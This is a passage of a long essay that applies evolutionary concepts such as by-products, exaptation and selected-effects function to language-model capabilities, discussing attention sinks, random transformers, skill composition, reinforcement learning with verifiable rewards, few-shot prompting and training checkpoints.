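Softmax causes the sink. Ran-Milo also proved that a layer can solve the task without a sink if it uses ReLU attention, which replaces negative scores with zero and doesn't force the weights to add up to one. When he trained small models of both kinds, they reached comparable accuracy, but only the softmax models developed sinks. For softmax models with several layers, he proved only that a sink must appear in at least one layer and at some position.

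The same change works in language models. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained models with about 60 million non-embedding parameters and varied the attention rule. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average.

| Attention rule | Heads with a sink on the first token | Loss on held-out text |
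|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Softmax with a spare position that carries no information | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Sigmoid, with weights rescaled to add up to one | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid, without rescaling | 0.4% | 3.70 |

Sigmoid is another function that turns attention scores into weights. Attention sinks also appeared with sigmoid when the weights had to add up to one, but they nearly vanished without this requirement. When a spare position was available, 73% of the heads used it as their sink instead of the first token. In models with a billion parameters, sigmoid attention that didn't rescale the weights to add up to one reduced the share of heads with sinks from 45.1% to 2.5%, while the loss rose only from 3.07 to 3.10.

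Attention sinks therefore have all three of Solé and Valverde's marks. But softmax doesn't produce sinks without training. Gu and colleagues found that they appeared only after one or two thousand training steps, and not at all in models trained on too little data. This raises the question of whether training produces sinks because they help.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they stop a model from mixing information too much. Every layer of attention blends information from different tokens, and after many layers their representations can become too similar to tell apart. A head that puts its weight on the first token leaves the others as they were. In Gemma 7B, changing a single word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", spread much further through the model's representations when the start marker had been removed. In a 120-million-parameter model trained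 with this marker always present, removing it eliminated the sinks and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

That increase shows how much the finished model depended on its sinks, but a model trained without them might have done just as well, as Gu and colleagues' models did. Barbero and colleagues also reason that sinks must be important because they are widespread and nobody designed them. Gould and Lewontin warned against this kind of inference because by-products can be widespread too, like the triangles found under every dome on rounded arches.

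In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 billion weights and found that attention sinks make some heads concentrate on nearby words, which is useful for local sentence structure. But when they added gates that could turn down each head's output depending on the current text, the sinks disappeared and the models predicted text about as well as before.

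These results make sense if we separate the sink from what it achieves, which is switching off a head when that helps the model. A softmax model does this by putting the unwanted weight on a harmless token, while a model with gates or unscaled sigmoid attention can do it directly. The leftover weight is a by-product of softmax, like the triangles under the dome, and the sink is a use of that weight that arises in training, like the mosaics that fill the triangles. The sink in a softmax model is therefore not a by-product in the strict sense, because without it the model would need another way to switch heads off.

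The spikes that often accompany sinks are a better candidate. In many models, a few of the numbers that represent the first token grow to thousands of times the usual size. Sun and colleagues call these numbers spikes and found that they help to create sinks. Before each attention layer, normalisation rescales a token's numbers to a standard overall size. When one number is enormous, this shrinks all the others to almost nothing. The first token then looks nearly the same in every text, so heads can easily learn to find it.

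However, once a spike is large enough to dominate, making it larger changes almost nothing after the rescaling. When Sun and colleagues turned off weight decay, the largest spike grew from about 3,800 to over 12,000, while sinks became rarer and predictions slightly worse. When they added a second normalisation step, the largest spike shrank to 520, with about as many sinks and slightly better predictions. The extra size seems to be a by-product in the strict sense because, like the printed w², it grows through changes that training makes for other reasons.

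Sinks and spikes are not capabilities, because people don't use a model for its ability to ignore text. To find a capability that might come from how a network is built, we can look at networks before training.

### Abilities in random networks

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, trained only the outer parts of a transformer. These are the embeddings, which turn each token and its position into a list of numbers before the first layer, and the unembedding, which turns the final lists into probabilities for the next token. Zhong and Andreas left the two middle layers, with their attention heads and MLPs, at their random starting values and trained the embeddings and the unembedding separately for each of four tasks:

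- **Modular addition:** add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 199, so that 150 and 100 give 51.
- **Retrieval:** read up to 30 markers, each followed by a value, then a repeated marker, and give the value that followed it the first time.
- **Decimal addition:** add two ten-digit numbers, digit by digit.
- **Parentheses:** decide whether a string of up to 60 opening and closing parentheses is balanced.

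These are the median accuracies over ten random starts. Width is the length of the lists that represent the tokens.

| Task | Random middle, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Random middle, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Retrieval | 100.0% | 100.0% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Decimal addition | 100.0% | 100.0% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
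| Parentheses | 100.0% | 92.3% | 87.3% | 100.0% |

The wide networks with random middle layers solved every task. On the retrieval task, two untrained heads worked together like the induction heads in trained models.

Networks with random middle layers did much worse when they had to store information. When the task was to memorise arbitrary answers for pairs of numbers, a fully trained network of width 128 learned 80.5% of them and one with random middle layers learned 4.5%. The random network had fewer trainable weights, but it also stored less in each one, 0.4 bits compared with 2.9. On simple children's stories, a random network of width 512 had a loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 after full training. The random network's sentences were mostly grammatical but made little sense.

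Zhong and Andreas conclude that some algorithmic abilities are present in transformers before training. A wide random network performs a huge number of calculations at once, and some of them happen to be close to what a simple task requires. Training the embeddings steers the input into a small part of the network's internal space where the useful calculation takes place. Width matters because a narrow network performs fewer calculations, so a useful one is less likely to be among them. In another experiment, random networks could imitate a target transformer well only if the target was very narrow.

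These networks could not add before they were trained, however. Their original embeddings were random, so the symbols for 150 and 100 had no relation to those numbers. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the unembedding, the network got 0.4% of new modular additions right, which is about what it would get by guessing. Training also rewarded success on each task directly, so the ability to add is not a by-product of training. It lowered the loss, and the embeddings that make it possible are there because they did too.

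Training never changed the middle layers, so their calculations come from how the developers built the transformer and chose its starting values. The trained embeddings use those calculations. In Gould and Vrba's terms, the middle layers are an exaptation for addition, like the open skull seams that ease a mammal's birth, and the trained embeddings are adaptations. This kind of training is also closer to selection than most training is, because it finds calculations that already exist.

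Addition in an ordinary language model may have a different origin, because full training also changes the middle layers. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether full training gradually develops the calculations that were there at the start or replaces them. Copying in an ordinary model could similarly have begun with heads that happened to match earlier tokens a little, but the experiments that changed the loss suggest that training then strengthened copying because it was useful.

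*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) leaves even the embeddings random. It proves that a prompt can make such a network reproduce the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a standard statistical method that predicts a label by averaging the labels of known examples and giving similar examples more weight:

prediction for x = Σ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σ K(x, xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its label, and K measures similarity. If K is the exponential of a score, this is the softmax rule, and the labels are the information that attention copies. In the restaurant prompt, suppose the new compliment scores 2 with the earlier compliment and 0 with each of the two complaints. The label "Red" then gets e²/(e² + 2), or about 79% of the weight, so a single attention head could find the right label.

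This suggests that a simple form of learning from examples is built into softmax attention. But in the restaurant prompt the scores have to reflect what the reviews mean, which requires training, because random embeddings don't place compliments near one another. A proof that suitable prompts exist also doesn't show that an ordinary list of examples would work in an untrained network.

### New combinations of skills

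The third possible source of by-products is generalisation, where a model does something that its training data did not contain. Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal made an influential argument for this in 2023. Understanding a passage of text usually takes several skills at once, such as following a metaphor, spotting irony and keeping track of who knows what. The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of skills, and 1,000 skills allow about 8.25 trillion combinations of five. If each passage in a training set of 10 billion used a different combination, the set would still cover only about 0.12% of them. So a model that can handle most combinations of five must also handle many that were not in its training data.

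To explain how this could happen, their theory assumes that each passage draws on a random set of skills and that the model's loss reflects how many passages it fails to understand. As the loss falls, the model fails on fewer passages, and because the skills are scattered at random across passages, the remaining failures cannot all involve the same few skills for long. The model therefore gets better at most skills and most combinations of them, including combinations that do not occur in training. The assumption of randomness is doubtful, since irony occurs with gossip more often than with tax law, but the counting argument doesn't depend on it.

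Arora, Goyal and their colleagues then tested models with an exercise called Skill-Mix. They picked a few skills and a topic at random and asked the model for a short text on the topic that showed all the skills. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills. The researchers inferred by counting that it could not have seen most of the combinations in training, but they did not search its training data, which is not public. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on texts that combined two or three skills. The models got better at combining four or five, and at combining skills left out of the fine-tuning data.

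Is a new combination a by-product? No training step rewarded that particular combination, so it may seem that training couldn't have favoured it. But there are about 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, and a network that learns to add them sees only a tiny fraction in training. Nobody would say that the network's ability to add is an adaptation while each correct answer to a new sum is a by-product. The new sum is another instance of the ability that training rewarded. (Whether the new instance also inherits a function is a separate question.)

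The same reasoning applies to skills if training rewarded a general ability to combine them. This is plausible because almost every passage of ordinary text requires a reader to use several skills together. Zhao and colleagues' results also support it, since practice with some combinations helped models with others. That practice should not have helped much if separate skills combined by themselves, although it may also have taught the models how to approach the exercise.

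A model's ability to follow a new mapping from restaurant reviews to colours is harder to classify, because it is still unclear whether training rewarded learning unfamiliar mappings or only copying and recognising familiar tasks. The ability is a by-product only if training did not reward learning such mappings, but the prompt is equally new in either case. So showing that a capability goes beyond the training data isn't enough to show that it is a by-product.

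### Capacities without an optimising process of their own

The philosopher Lotem Elber-Dorozko raises a similar problem about brains. Neuroscientists often train a network on a task that people can do, such as recognising objects, and then compare the network with brain activity. In *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, Elber-Dorozko warns that this works only if some process also optimised the brain for that capacity, and that many capacities did not arise this way.

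Some capabilities are side effects of others. Someone who had never seen a light bulb might notice that it gives off heat and build a radiator to explain how it does so. The radiator would produce the same heat but wouldn't explain why the bulb passes electricity through a thin wire inside a glass case. Likewise, brains did not evolve for chess, so one writer thinks it would be astonishing if they played it the same way as a program built only for chess.

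Other capacities are described too narrowly. Telling zebras from tigers is only part of a much broader ability to recognise things, though it isn't a side effect, because it helped our ancestors survive. A network trained only on zebras and tigers might learn to call every black-and-white object a zebra. People don't do this because they also have to recognise chessboards and pedestrian crossings.

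These two cases are easy to confuse in language models. Combining irony with tax law in a short text is a narrow description of a broader ability that training rewarded, like telling zebras from tigers. The enormous size of a spike is more like a side effect, such as the heat of the bulb. We should not expect to find a separate mechanism that training built for either one. But if we stopped rewarding the broader ability, the model should get worse at combining irony with tax law, while the spike could disappear without making predictions any worse.

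Elber-Dorozko acknowledges that there is no clear rule for how broadly to describe a capacity, since both the selection pressure and the trait can be described in more or less detail. But her examples suggest a practical test based on a model's mistakes. A mechanism built for one narrow task is likely to use shortcuts that fail outside it, as with the black-and-white objects, whereas a general mechanism should keep working when the details change.

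Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, argued that selection could not have produced the human brain, because the brain can do much more than our ancestors needed. Gould replied in *The Panda's Thumb* (1980) that a complex device built for one purpose can do many other things because of its structure. For example, a factory may install a computer only to issue pay cheques, but the machine can also analyse election results or play noughts and crosses.

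Whether the computer's other uses are by-products again depends on how we describe them. The factory bought a machine that could add up columns of numbers, and analysing elections involves the same kind of addition, even though the factory had no such use in mind. Noughts and crosses is further removed from payroll. The computer can play it only because its makers built a machine that can run any program, which was more than the factory needed, and somebody still has to write the program. A language model's prompt plays a similar role to that program, so a surprising answer may owe as much to the person who wrote the prompt as to an ability the model acquired in training.

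In *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), the roboticist Stefano Nolfi argues that language models acquire their surprising abilities indirectly, because accurate prediction requires them. To predict what a character in a story will say next, for example, a model has to work out what the character wants and which events the character knows about. Nolfi compares this with robots that evolved a way of communicating although researchers selected them only for finding food.

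On Nolfi's account, the abilities of language models are the opposite of by-products, even though he describes walking and flying as "side effects" of molecules' attempts to replicate. Understanding characters helps a model predict stories, just as flying helped animals reproduce and communication helped the robots find food. If he is right, these abilities are untargeted only in the sense that the training objective doesn't specify them. He also argues that a skill helps with prediction only to the extent that it works together with other skills, which is another reason to expect training to reward the ability to combine them.

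A model could get better at something that its training text never requires without lowering its prediction error, so he goes too far when he claims that any improvement in a model's skills always lowers it. This matters for his suggestion that models trained only to predict human writing will not develop abilities unknown to people, because the abilities of the people who wrote a text should be enough to understand it. That argument applies to abilities that training rewards because they help to predict text. By-products do not have to help with understanding anything that people wrote, so the argument gives no reason to think that they have the same limit.

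## How later training and use take over existing capabilities

Co-option begins when something uses an existing trait in a new way. The new use may affect whether the trait persists, and if it does, selection can then modify the trait. Feathers went through all of these stages in the scenario that Gould and Vrba described. The black heron uses its wings to shade the water, but the process seems to have gone no further than this new use, since the wings show no changes for shading.

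A language model's capability can go through the same sequence during pretraining or post-training, or over several generations of models as people find uses for it and developers respond.

### Heads that change their role

Some attention heads appear to change their role during pretraining. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which summarise a task, in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads.

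To identify function-vector heads, researchers recorded each head's average output over many prompts for one task, such as naming a country's capital. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so they no longer demonstrated the task, and inserted the recorded average into the model. If inserting the average made the right answer more probable, the head had been carrying information about the task.

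In seven of the twelve models, no head was in the top 2% for both copying and function-vector strength, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the two properties were correlated. In most models, a typical function-vector head copied more strongly than about 90% of heads.

Olsson and colleagues had argued that induction heads play a major part in in-context learning generally, beyond literal copying. Other researchers then found that removing induction heads made models worse at learning from examples. Yin and Steinhardt repeated this but spared the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, removing the remaining induction heads did about as little harm as removing heads at random. When they removed function-vector heads and spared the top induction heads, accuracy still fell substantially. But in models with more than 345 million weights, induction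 heads mattered more than function-vector heads for the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, which was the measure Olsson and colleagues had used.

Saved copies of seven of the models, from eight points in training, show how the heads developed. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that ended up carrying task information had high copying scores early in training that later fell as they made this change, and no head changed in the opposite direction.

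Yin and Steinhardt suggest that copying may help a model learn a more effective mechanism that then replaces it, although some function-vector heads never copied much. Alternatively, function-vector heads may both copy and carry task information, and their copying scores may fall only because they divide their attention between the two. If so, heads that carry task information without copying should matter less, but removing them does a lot of damage.

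If copying was a stepping stone, this is co-option within a single training run. Training would have built a head for copying, then modified it because it was also useful for carrying task information. The evidence for the order of events is better than the evidence for their causes, because Yin and Steinhardt did not measure whether the task information in these heads lowered the loss when the heads changed. Copying is also not a necessary first stage, since the model that Şahin and colleagues trained without rewarding copying still developed function-vector heads.

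### Rewards for correct answers

Post-training is a clearer case because developers change the objective. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the technical name for using task rewards that a program can check, the model writes several solutions to a problem, and training makes those with correct answers more probable and the others less so. A common method called GRPO weights each solution by its advantage:

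advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Suppose two of eight solutions are right, and right solutions score 1 and wrong ones 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If four were right, the advantages would be 1 and −1. A right solution therefore has a larger advantage when fewer of the others are right. This resembles the interaction that Garson requires of a population, although the competitors are pieces of text, not the mechanisms that produced them.

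If all eight solutions to a problem fail, every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing about that problem from the rewards. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes.

Pretraining plausibly supplies such a model. Web text includes worked solutions, and a model that can continue them step by step has a lower loss. But in pretraining the earlier steps always come from the text, so the model never has to reach an answer through steps of its own. Doing so puts an existing ability to a new use, and because of the rewards, that use affects what training keeps.

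### What the base model can already solve

Does this training add reasoning ability, or does it make a model use what it has more reliably? Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, investigated this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability p on each attempt, the expected value is:

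pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts.

Pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 1%. Its average pass@1 is 15.5% and its average pass@256 is about 96%. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, average pass@1 rises to 45% and average pass@256 falls to 50%.

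Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this when they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on difficult mathematics problems. These are the percentages of problems solved:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
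| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

They also tested a version of the same base model that other researchers had trained. The trained version solved 19 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, an American school competition, and the base model solved the same 19 and four others.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base model's successes. Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the 25 school-arithmetic problems it solved least often, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them. The base model also gave high probabilities to solutions the trained model had written, though the researchers checked this on only two problems.

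They conclude that the base model sets the upper limit on what the trained model can do, but their results include a few small exceptions. Models trained with three of the six methods they compared slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on new mathematics problems, and in one list of programming problems the trained model solved one that the base model had not.

Distillation, where a model learns from solutions that a stronger model wrote, had a different effect. A distilled model clearly outperformed its base model at every number of attempts tested. Yue and colleagues infer that distillation can introduce new patterns of reasoning.

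### Using existing steps at the right time

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for the same difference inside the models. They sorted the sentences in reasoning models' solutions into 5 to 15 kinds of step per model, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach. For each kind, they found a direction in the base model's internal activity that pushes the model towards that kind of step.

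They then built hybrid models in which the base model wrote the solution. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different token, the researchers identified which kind of step it was taking and added the matching direction to the base model's activity.

For four models trained from the base model by reinforcement learning alone, the hybrids closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between base and reasoning model. In the largest pair, with 32 billion weights, the base model solved 69.5% of school-arithmetic problems, the reasoning model 97.2% and the hybrid 95.5%. On average, the researchers adjusted the base model's activity at only 5% to 12% of tokens. For four distilled models, the hybrids closed about 11% of the gap.

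Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it could already take, while distillation installs new ones. But the hybrid relies heavily on the reasoning model, which determines where to intervene and which step to encourage, and the researchers optimised the directions to reproduce that model's choices. This help is not enough by itself, since hybrids with random directions did worse than the base model. On harder problems, the largest hybrid closed only about 60% of the gap, so the reasoning model may also have learned something the method misses. The poor results for distilled models could also partly reflect a failure to find the right directions.

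If the conclusion is right, reinforcement learning changes when a model uses its existing mechanisms more than how those mechanisms work. Such changes matter because a model that can check a calculation, but rarely does, gets little use from the ability. They are still secondary adaptations, because training selects them for producing correct answers.

### Problems that the base model seemed unable to solve

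Other researchers argue that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do. In 2025, Nvidia researchers working on the ProRL project reported that much longer training had this effect, including on problems that the base model never solved. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how standard training could hide such gains.

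In one study, a mathematics model with 7 billion weights made eight attempts at each training problem. If it succeeds once, its estimated success rate is 1/8, so its expected chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is practically 100%. Further training on that problem cannot extend the range of problems the model can solve, but it continues to raise the probability of the solutions the model already produces most often. Over the last 15 of 20 passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

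Chen and colleagues also followed problems that the base model had failed 256 times. During training, the model became able to solve some of them, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Those attempts would have given GRPO no training signal. This training instead penalised every wrong answer, so it could steer the model away from failed approaches without needing a successful attempt.

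A model that fails a problem 256 times may still have some ability to solve it. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem fails 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. If training raises its chance to 1%, it will probably succeed at least once in 256 attempts, and the problem will seem newly solvable. Since a language model gives every possible text some probability, the question is usually how rare a correct solution was before the training, rather than whether one was possible.

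A model can also become able to solve a whole problem without learning any new steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) emphasises that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. If each of ten independent steps succeeds half the time, the whole chain succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, but if each succeeds 90% of the time, it succeeds in about 35% of attempts. Training that improves existing steps can therefore bring apparently impossible problems within reach.

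Combining steps may itself be a skill that later training can extend only if the model already has some of it. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part problems. Without them, the model did not improve, even though it had mastered the separate skills. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models which had learned two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks carried over to the individual skills better than the reverse.

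Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) obtained a more positive result in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* They trained models to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The trained models could handle more numbers than they had practised with and build expressions with unfamiliar structures. These models may have started with more ability to combine operations than the models that failed elsewhere, which would make the results compatible.

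A few solutions from a teacher can substantially improve the results of reinforcement learning. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues selected 20 problems at or just beyond a model's limits, trained the model on a teacher's solutions, and then applied reinforcement learning. Averaged over five starting models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Reinforcement learning alone does not explain the gain, because the teacher supplied solutions that the models had rarely or never found. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also found that adding a stage of training before reinforcement learning gave a 10.8% advantage on difficult, unfamiliar tasks over spending the same computation on reinforcement learning alone.

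Step-by-step reasoning looks like a co-opted ability. Pretraining produced a version of it that sometimes led to correct answers, and reinforcement learning then made the successful uses more frequent and perhaps the individual steps more reliable. There is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning alone can create a kind of reasoning with no precursor in the base model.

### Few-shot prompting as a target

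People can also co-opt a capability by finding a use for it, and developers may then start to train for that use. This happened with few-shot prompting, which means putting a few worked examples in the prompt. Radford and colleagues tried it with GPT-2, and Brown and colleagues tested it systematically with GPT-3.

Test designers soon adopted the method. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with up to five sample questions to include in the prompt. Yue and colleagues say few-shot examples remain common in tests of base models, but they left them out of their own tests to avoid influencing the models' reasoning.

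When developers compare models by such scores, the ability to learn from examples can affect which designs and training data they keep. But this selection, like selection among training runs, explains only differences between models.

In 2021, Min and colleagues introduced MetaICL, which trains a pretrained model directly for in-context learning. It trains the model on many tasks with examples in the prompt and measures the loss on the final answer. By design, using the examples helps to lower this loss, so any changes the training makes to the model to improve that use are secondary adaptations.

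A co-opted trait can also lose its use. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in 2025 that its reasoning model R1 performed worse when prompts included examples, and advised users to describe the problem directly. By then, instruction tuning had given people another way to tell a model what to do.

### Play-Doh and WD-40

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that recruitment of this kind can change what a model is for. One of their examples is Play-Doh, which its manufacturer first sold as a wallpaper cleaner. Children began to play with it, and the manufacturer responded by adding colours and making moulds. Play-Doh became a toy both because children used it as one and because its manufacturer developed it for play.

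Grzankowski and colleagues contrast this with WD-40, which engineers designed to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but its makers have left the basic product largely unchanged, so the researchers think it is still just a water displacer, however well it lubricates.

They put language models in the same category as Play-Doh, which was sold as a wallpaper cleaner before it became a toy. Pretraining optimises a model to predict the next token, but later training optimises it to answer questions, give advice and tell jokes. These become things the model is for, so "just a next-token predictor" is no longer an adequate description.

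They add that describing models as token predictors leaves too much unexplained. Suppose one model learns to answer questions about baseball and another learns to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, but this does not explain why only one can describe how to whisk an egg.

The Play-Doh argument is about whole models and does not automatically apply to each of their abilities. A company might train a model to write medical reports without affecting how it copies repeated names. Copying would acquire a new function in this way only if the later training changed or preserved it because it helped with the reports.

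The verdict on WD-40 is too strict because it overlooks preservation. If shops would have stopped selling WD-40 had nobody bought it for squeaky hinges, then its value as a lubricant helps explain why it is still on sale, even if nobody changed the formula. Biologists count a trait as an adaptation if selection kept it for what it does, whether or not selection also altered it. Theories that base function on recent selection rely on this point. Under theories in which users can confer functions, WD-40 could count as a lubricant regardless of its sales history.

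Grzankowski and colleagues also compare reinforcement learning with evolution. When a response succeeds, the learner gives it more weight, much as successful individuals become more common in a population. Grzankowski and colleagues apply the comparison to next-token prediction, but it fits GRPO better, because GRPO scores the model's own attempts against one another.

### Whether every adaptation was once an exaptation

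In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett objected that the term "exaptation" does not pick out a special class of traits. No function has existed forever, so every adaptation developed from earlier structures that had some other use or none. Every adaptation is therefore an exaptation if we go back far enough.

His point seems to apply even more strongly to neural networks, because they start from random weights. Every useful attention head in a transformer developed from one that had no use. If that were enough to count as exaptation, every trained mechanism would qualify.

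The term "exaptation" can still be informative if we specify the use and when it began. Feathers already had an elaborate structure before any animal flew with them, and that structure made flight possible. We can likewise ask how much of a mechanism was in place when a network began to use it in a new way. Zhong and Andreas trained only the outer parts of their networks, so the middle layers' calculations were there from the start. In an ordinary model, an induction head may have begun as only a faint tendency to match tokens. Calling both exaptations would hide a large difference in how much training had to build.

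In *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* (1998), the psychologist David Buss and his colleagues called for stricter standards of evidence. They asked anyone who proposes an exaptation to specify the trait's original function, or the adaptation it was a by-product of, along with its new function and the process that led from one to the other. They also expected natural selection to have helped establish or maintain the new function.

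Gould and the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd replied in *Exaptation Revisited* (2017), published 15 years after Gould's death. They argued that Buss and his colleagues had changed the concept by requiring that selection also favoured the new use. On that definition, exaptations are a kind of adaptation, and biologists no longer have a word for useful traits that selection never favoured for their present use.

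When people first prompted GPT-2 with example translations, its ability to learn from them was useful in a new way but had not yet affected anyone's choice of model or training method. Under Gould and Vrba's original definition, which Lloyd and Gould defend, we can already call the ability an exaptation, if pretraining had not rewarded learning from such lists of examples. On Buss and colleagues' account, it would not count as one until the new use affected what developers kept. The original definition is more helpful here because it separates finding a use for an ability from training for that use.

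Gould and Vrba applied "exaptation" to traits that help the organism itself survive and reproduce, whereas translation helps a language model's users. Usefulness to people resembles usefulness to an organism only when it affects which models or mechanisms persist. Applying the term to language models therefore loosens the original definition, and Buss and colleagues' questions about origin and process are still worth asking.

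### What dated checkpoints add

Biologists often cannot answer those questions, because fossils preserve little behaviour and few soft tissues. AI developers can save copies of a network, called checkpoints, at known points in training, and researchers can test each one. Checkpoints allowed Yin and Steinhardt to show that attention heads copied tokens before they carried information about the task.

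A series of checkpoints can also show changes that a final score hides. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, pass@256 fell overall, even though the model could solve some problems that it couldn't before. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting which problems the base model could solve but the trained model could not, along with the trained model's final score.

But checkpoints help only if they start early enough. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tested a model with a billion weights at 13 checkpoints during reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on school arithmetic rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. They also planted mistakes in its solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. For one kind of mistake, the classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at every checkpoint, where 0.5 is chance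 and 1 is perfect. Scores for the other kinds were similarly flat.

The paper concludes that the training changed which answers the model gave but not its internal representation of mistakes. But the first checkpoint came after 200 steps of reinforcement learning, so the paper could not detect earlier changes. It also treats a rise in pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9% as proof that the model already had the necessary knowledge. That rise is only three of the 128 test problems, and an increase during training does not show what the model could do beforehand.

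Even a complete record would show only the order of events. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to test whether copying helps function-vector heads develop. More generally, researchers can restart training twice from the same checkpoint, once with rewards for the new use and once without. If the trait changes in the relevant way only in the run that rewards the new use, the change is a secondary adaptation. Nobody can rerun the evolution of feathers, but researchers can run this experiment on a model if they have the checkpoints, the training data and enough computing power. Outside researchers seldom have all of these for the largest commercial models.

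## What selection-based theories of function say

Even with a complete training history, researchers need a theory of what functions are to decide whether a capability has one. The most widely held theories define a thing's function in terms of its past. On a selected-effects theory, a thing's function is the effect for which selection favoured things of its type. Versions of the theory differ over which part of the past counts, and they have different implications for the same network.

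The theories in this section all assume some process of selection. When they imply that a mechanism in a network has a function, anyone who agrees with Garson has to add the condition that the mechanism outcompeted rivals.

### Why functions depend on the past

These theories refine Wright's proposal, which the example of the leaking gas hose showed to be too broad. The philosopher Karen Neander made the idea more exact for biology in 1991. She defined an organ's function, roughly, as doing what organs of the same type did that helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and that led natural selection to favour the genes for those organs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) quotes her definition. Ruth Millikan's broader theory, published in 1984, also covers learning and language.

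Defining functions by history allows for malfunction. The pineal gland has the function of secreting the hormone melatonin. A gland too damaged to secrete any still has this function, because selection favoured earlier glands for secreting melatonin, so the damaged gland is malfunctioning. If its function were only what it can do now, secreting melatonin would not be its function, and its failure to do so would not be a malfunction.

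The same contrast applies to a trained network. Suppose training strengthened an attention head because it copied repeated tokens, and an engineer then scrambles its weights. If the head now fails to copy, it is malfunctioning. Another head that never copied anything is not malfunctioning when it fails to do so. The definition refers to ancestors, which a head doesn't have, so earlier states of the same head have to take their place.

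### Recent selection and maintenance

Selection favoured the forelimbs of the penguin's ancestors for flight, but a penguin's flippers are not malfunctioning when it cannot fly. In the 1990s, Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed "modern history" theories, on which recent selection determines a trait's function. After a trait has spread to the whole population, selection can still maintain it by removing harmful mutations. Selection requires some variation, so Schwartz suggested in 1999 that a trait keeps its function through a period without variation as long as it is still useful.

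Selection can also maintain a trait that it did not build. *The role of purifying selection in the origin and maintenance of complex function* (Brunet, Doolittle and Bielawski, 2021) explains how. Suppose two proteins, A and B, happen to stick together and stabilise each other, although neither needs the other yet. Mutations that would make A or B unstable on its own now do no harm, so they accumulate. Eventually each protein is unstable without the other, and selection removes individuals that lose only one. The organism is no better off than its ancestors, and losing both proteins at once might help it slightly.

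A network can come to depend on a part in a similar way. For example, some language models depend on attention sinks, though models with a different attention rule can work without them.

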